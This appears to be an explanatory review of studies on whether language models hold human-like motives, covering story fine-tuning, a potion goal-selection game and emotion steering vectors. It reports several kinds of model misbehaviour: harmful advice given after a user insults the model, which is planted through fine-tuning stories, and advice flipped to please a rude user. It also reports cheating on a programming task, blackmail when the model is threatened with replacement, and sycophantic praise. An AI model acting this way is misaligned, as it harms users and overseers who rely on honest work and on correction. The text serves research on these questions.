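If a model represents the Assistant with the same machinery it uses for people in stories, training it on stories about people might change the Assistant. *Story Imprinting* (2026) tests this by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person asks another for advice and no AI appears. In 100 of them, the person asking suddenly becomes insulting, and the helper begins to give subtly harmful advice while staying friendly in tone. In the other 5,900, everyone is polite and the advice stays good.

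Another model then played a user who asked the Assistant for advice on matters such as medicine, finance and home safety, in 12 situations that did not occur in the stories. When the user became rude partway through, the Assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations. In one, it first gave safe advice about a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping, then recommended bypassing the breaker after a rude message. When the user stayed polite, the Assistant never gave harmful advice. A model fine-tuned only on polite stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of conversations with rude users.

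Harmful advice after an insult would look like spite in a person, but in a language model it can come from something nearly opposite. A second model, Kimi-K2.6, sometimes gave harmful advice to rude users even without the sabotage stories. In the transcripts that the researchers read, it seemed to take the insult as a rejection of its safe advice and reversed the advice to please the user. This explanation fits GPT-4.1 less well, because GPT-4.1 rarely gave rude users harmful advice before it saw the sabotage stories.

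The researchers also tested whether the Assistant would pick up a preference that no character states. In these stories, a helper gives good advice about spreadsheets, but the narrator describes body language that suggests dislike, such as fingers pausing over the keys. After fine-tuning on the stories, Kimi-K2.6 became less likely to choose spreadsheet tasks over emotional support. The stories contained no such choices, so the model did not copy this behaviour directly.

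The Assistant may have avoided spreadsheets only because the stories linked them with unpleasant words, not because it acquired anything from the character. Sofroniew and colleagues had already found that adding unpleasant emotion vectors to an activity makes the model prefer it less. But a further experiment counts against this explanation, at least as a general account of how traits pass from stories to the Assistant. It mixed stories in which helpful characters start talking about bees when they hear "don't" with stories in which dismissive characters start talking about crows. The Assistant mostly picked up the habit of talking about bees. When prompted to be unhelpful and dismissive, the model picked up traits from dismissive characters more often. Association alone would not explain why characters have more influence when they resemble the one the model is portraying.

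This is evidence that a model represents the Assistant and human characters in shared terms, which supports applying some human psychology to the Assistant. *Story Imprinting* notes that the result may also conflict with the persona selection model, because the stories showed only people but still changed the Assistant.

The result is weaker as evidence of motives, because the method can also transfer habits that have no motive behind them, such as talking about bees whenever someone says "don't". The researchers would have to examine more of the Assistant's behavior to tell whether it had acquired a motive or a habit. If the insulted Assistant felt something like spite, it would probably harm the user in other ways when it had the chance, and stop after a sincere apology. There would be no reason to expect either behavior if it had only learned to give bad advice after an insult.

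### Choosing which potion to brew

People also pursue goals that nobody has set for them, often out of curiosity. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) compared language models with 175 people who had played a game about alchemy. In each round, a player chose one of six potions to brew and then guessed its ingredients in order. Two-ingredient potions were easier than four-ingredient ones, and some recipes contained clues to others. After 144 rounds of free choice, players took a surprise test on all six recipes and two new ones. They earned nothing extra for learning recipes, so they tried to learn them largely out of interest.

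The researchers turned the game into text and ran it 50 times with Centaur, the model trained to predict human choices, and 50 times with each of four general-purpose models: Qwen3 32B, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People brewed the potion they had chosen in 40% of the free rounds and scored 64% on the six familiar recipes in the test. GPT-5 and Qwen3 did better than people in the free rounds but much worse in the test, because they tended to find a recipe that worked and keep using it. Most models also favoured whichever potion came first in the list, although its position had nothing to do with learning.

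Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception. It scored almost perfectly on the familiar recipes and resembled people in how often it chose easy potions and how often it repeated a choice. But it spread its choices over the six potions less evenly than people did.

Different runs of the same model were also much alike, so the models did not match the players as a population. To test whether the models resembled any individual player, Molinaro and colleagues described each model and person by several measures of performance and choice, then found the human player most similar to each. Every model was farther from its closest human than people typically were from theirs. Asking the models to reason step by step or to act as the student participants made little difference.

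The written format probably didn't cause the difference, since GPT-5.4 played the original game on a computer and the conclusions were the same. But the distance between a model and the closest human included performance as well as the choice of goals. A near-perfect player will measure as far from most people even if it picks potions for the same reasons, just as the version of Model D that never drops a carry doesn't match anyone's errors. The measure therefore exaggerates how far Gemini's goals were from human ones.

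The result is better evidence about models like GPT-5, which kept brewing the same potion. Curious behaviour is only weak evidence that a model is curious, because the model could be imitating the many curious people in human writing. Repeating the same potion is more informative because the model could have imitated curiosity but didn't. It may have treated the game as a request to succeed as often as possible, which would make repeating a known recipe sensible. But people could have done the same, and most of them still explored. Whatever the reason, anyone who expected human curiosity from GPT-5 would have predicted its behaviour wrongly.

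Molinaro and colleagues studied one kind of motivation and did not examine the models' internal processes. Their result counts against assuming that a model with some human motives has all of them. It is compatible with the evidence about desperation, because a model could respond to failure as people do but behave differently from them when free to choose.

### Comparing the causal roles

The table compares the experiments on three parts of a motive's causal role, and on whether the researchers tested the behaviour in new situations.

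| | What raises the state | What it drives | Trade-offs | New situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lehr and colleagues | Being offered a choice | Ratings of one leader | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Failed tests, a threat of replacement | Cheating, blackmail | "Calm" and "nervous" hold it back | Programming and office scenarios |
| *Story Imprinting* | An insult, after training | Harmful advice | Not tested | 12 situations absent from the stories |
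| Molinaro and colleagues | Not tested | Choice of potions | Easy success against learning | A reworded game and a second game |

Sofroniew and colleagues have the strongest case because they changed the state itself and found effects in two quite different settings. Lehr and colleagues have the weakest case because many different processes could shift ratings of one politician. An assistant with a real need for consistency should show it in other situations too, for example by defending a bad recommendation more stubbornly when it chose the recommendation itself.

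The largest gap in these tests is the study of trade-offs. Adding the "calm" or "nervous" vector reduces blackmail, which suggests that states in the model compete, but nobody varied how much effort or sacrifice an action would require. In the blackmail scenario, researchers could give Alex an honest way to argue against its replacement and gradually make it harder to use. If desperation works as it does in people, adding the "desperate" vector should barely increase blackmail when the honest option is easy, and should increase it more as that option becomes harder. If the vector just makes the model write like a desperate character in a thriller, Alex should threaten the executive however easy the honest option is.

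The steering experiments also bear on the argument that an assistant praises a weak essay because it wants to be liked, and that the same want will lead it to hide its mistakes. Sofroniew and colleagues tested how steering affected *sycophancy*, the tendency to put approval ahead of accuracy. In one test, the user believed that his paintings predicted the future. Without steering, the model politely suggested that he was noticing coincidences. When steered toward "loving", it told him that his art "connects past, present and future" and called it a gift.

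"Happy" and "calm" also increased sycophancy, while "afraid" made the model harsher and had mixed effects on sycophancy. The model's sycophancy therefore looks more like praise given out of warmth than praise given for fear of being disliked, although fear of disapproval may differ from fear in general.

Cheating on the list task comes close to hiding a mistake, because the model delivers a function that gives wrong totals for some lists. If a single desire caused both flattery and concealment, a change that increased one should usually increase the other, but adding the "calm" vector made the model more sycophantic and less likely to cheat. The assistant may still want to be liked, through some state that these vectors do not capture, but its flattery alone is not a good reason to expect it to hide a faulty program.
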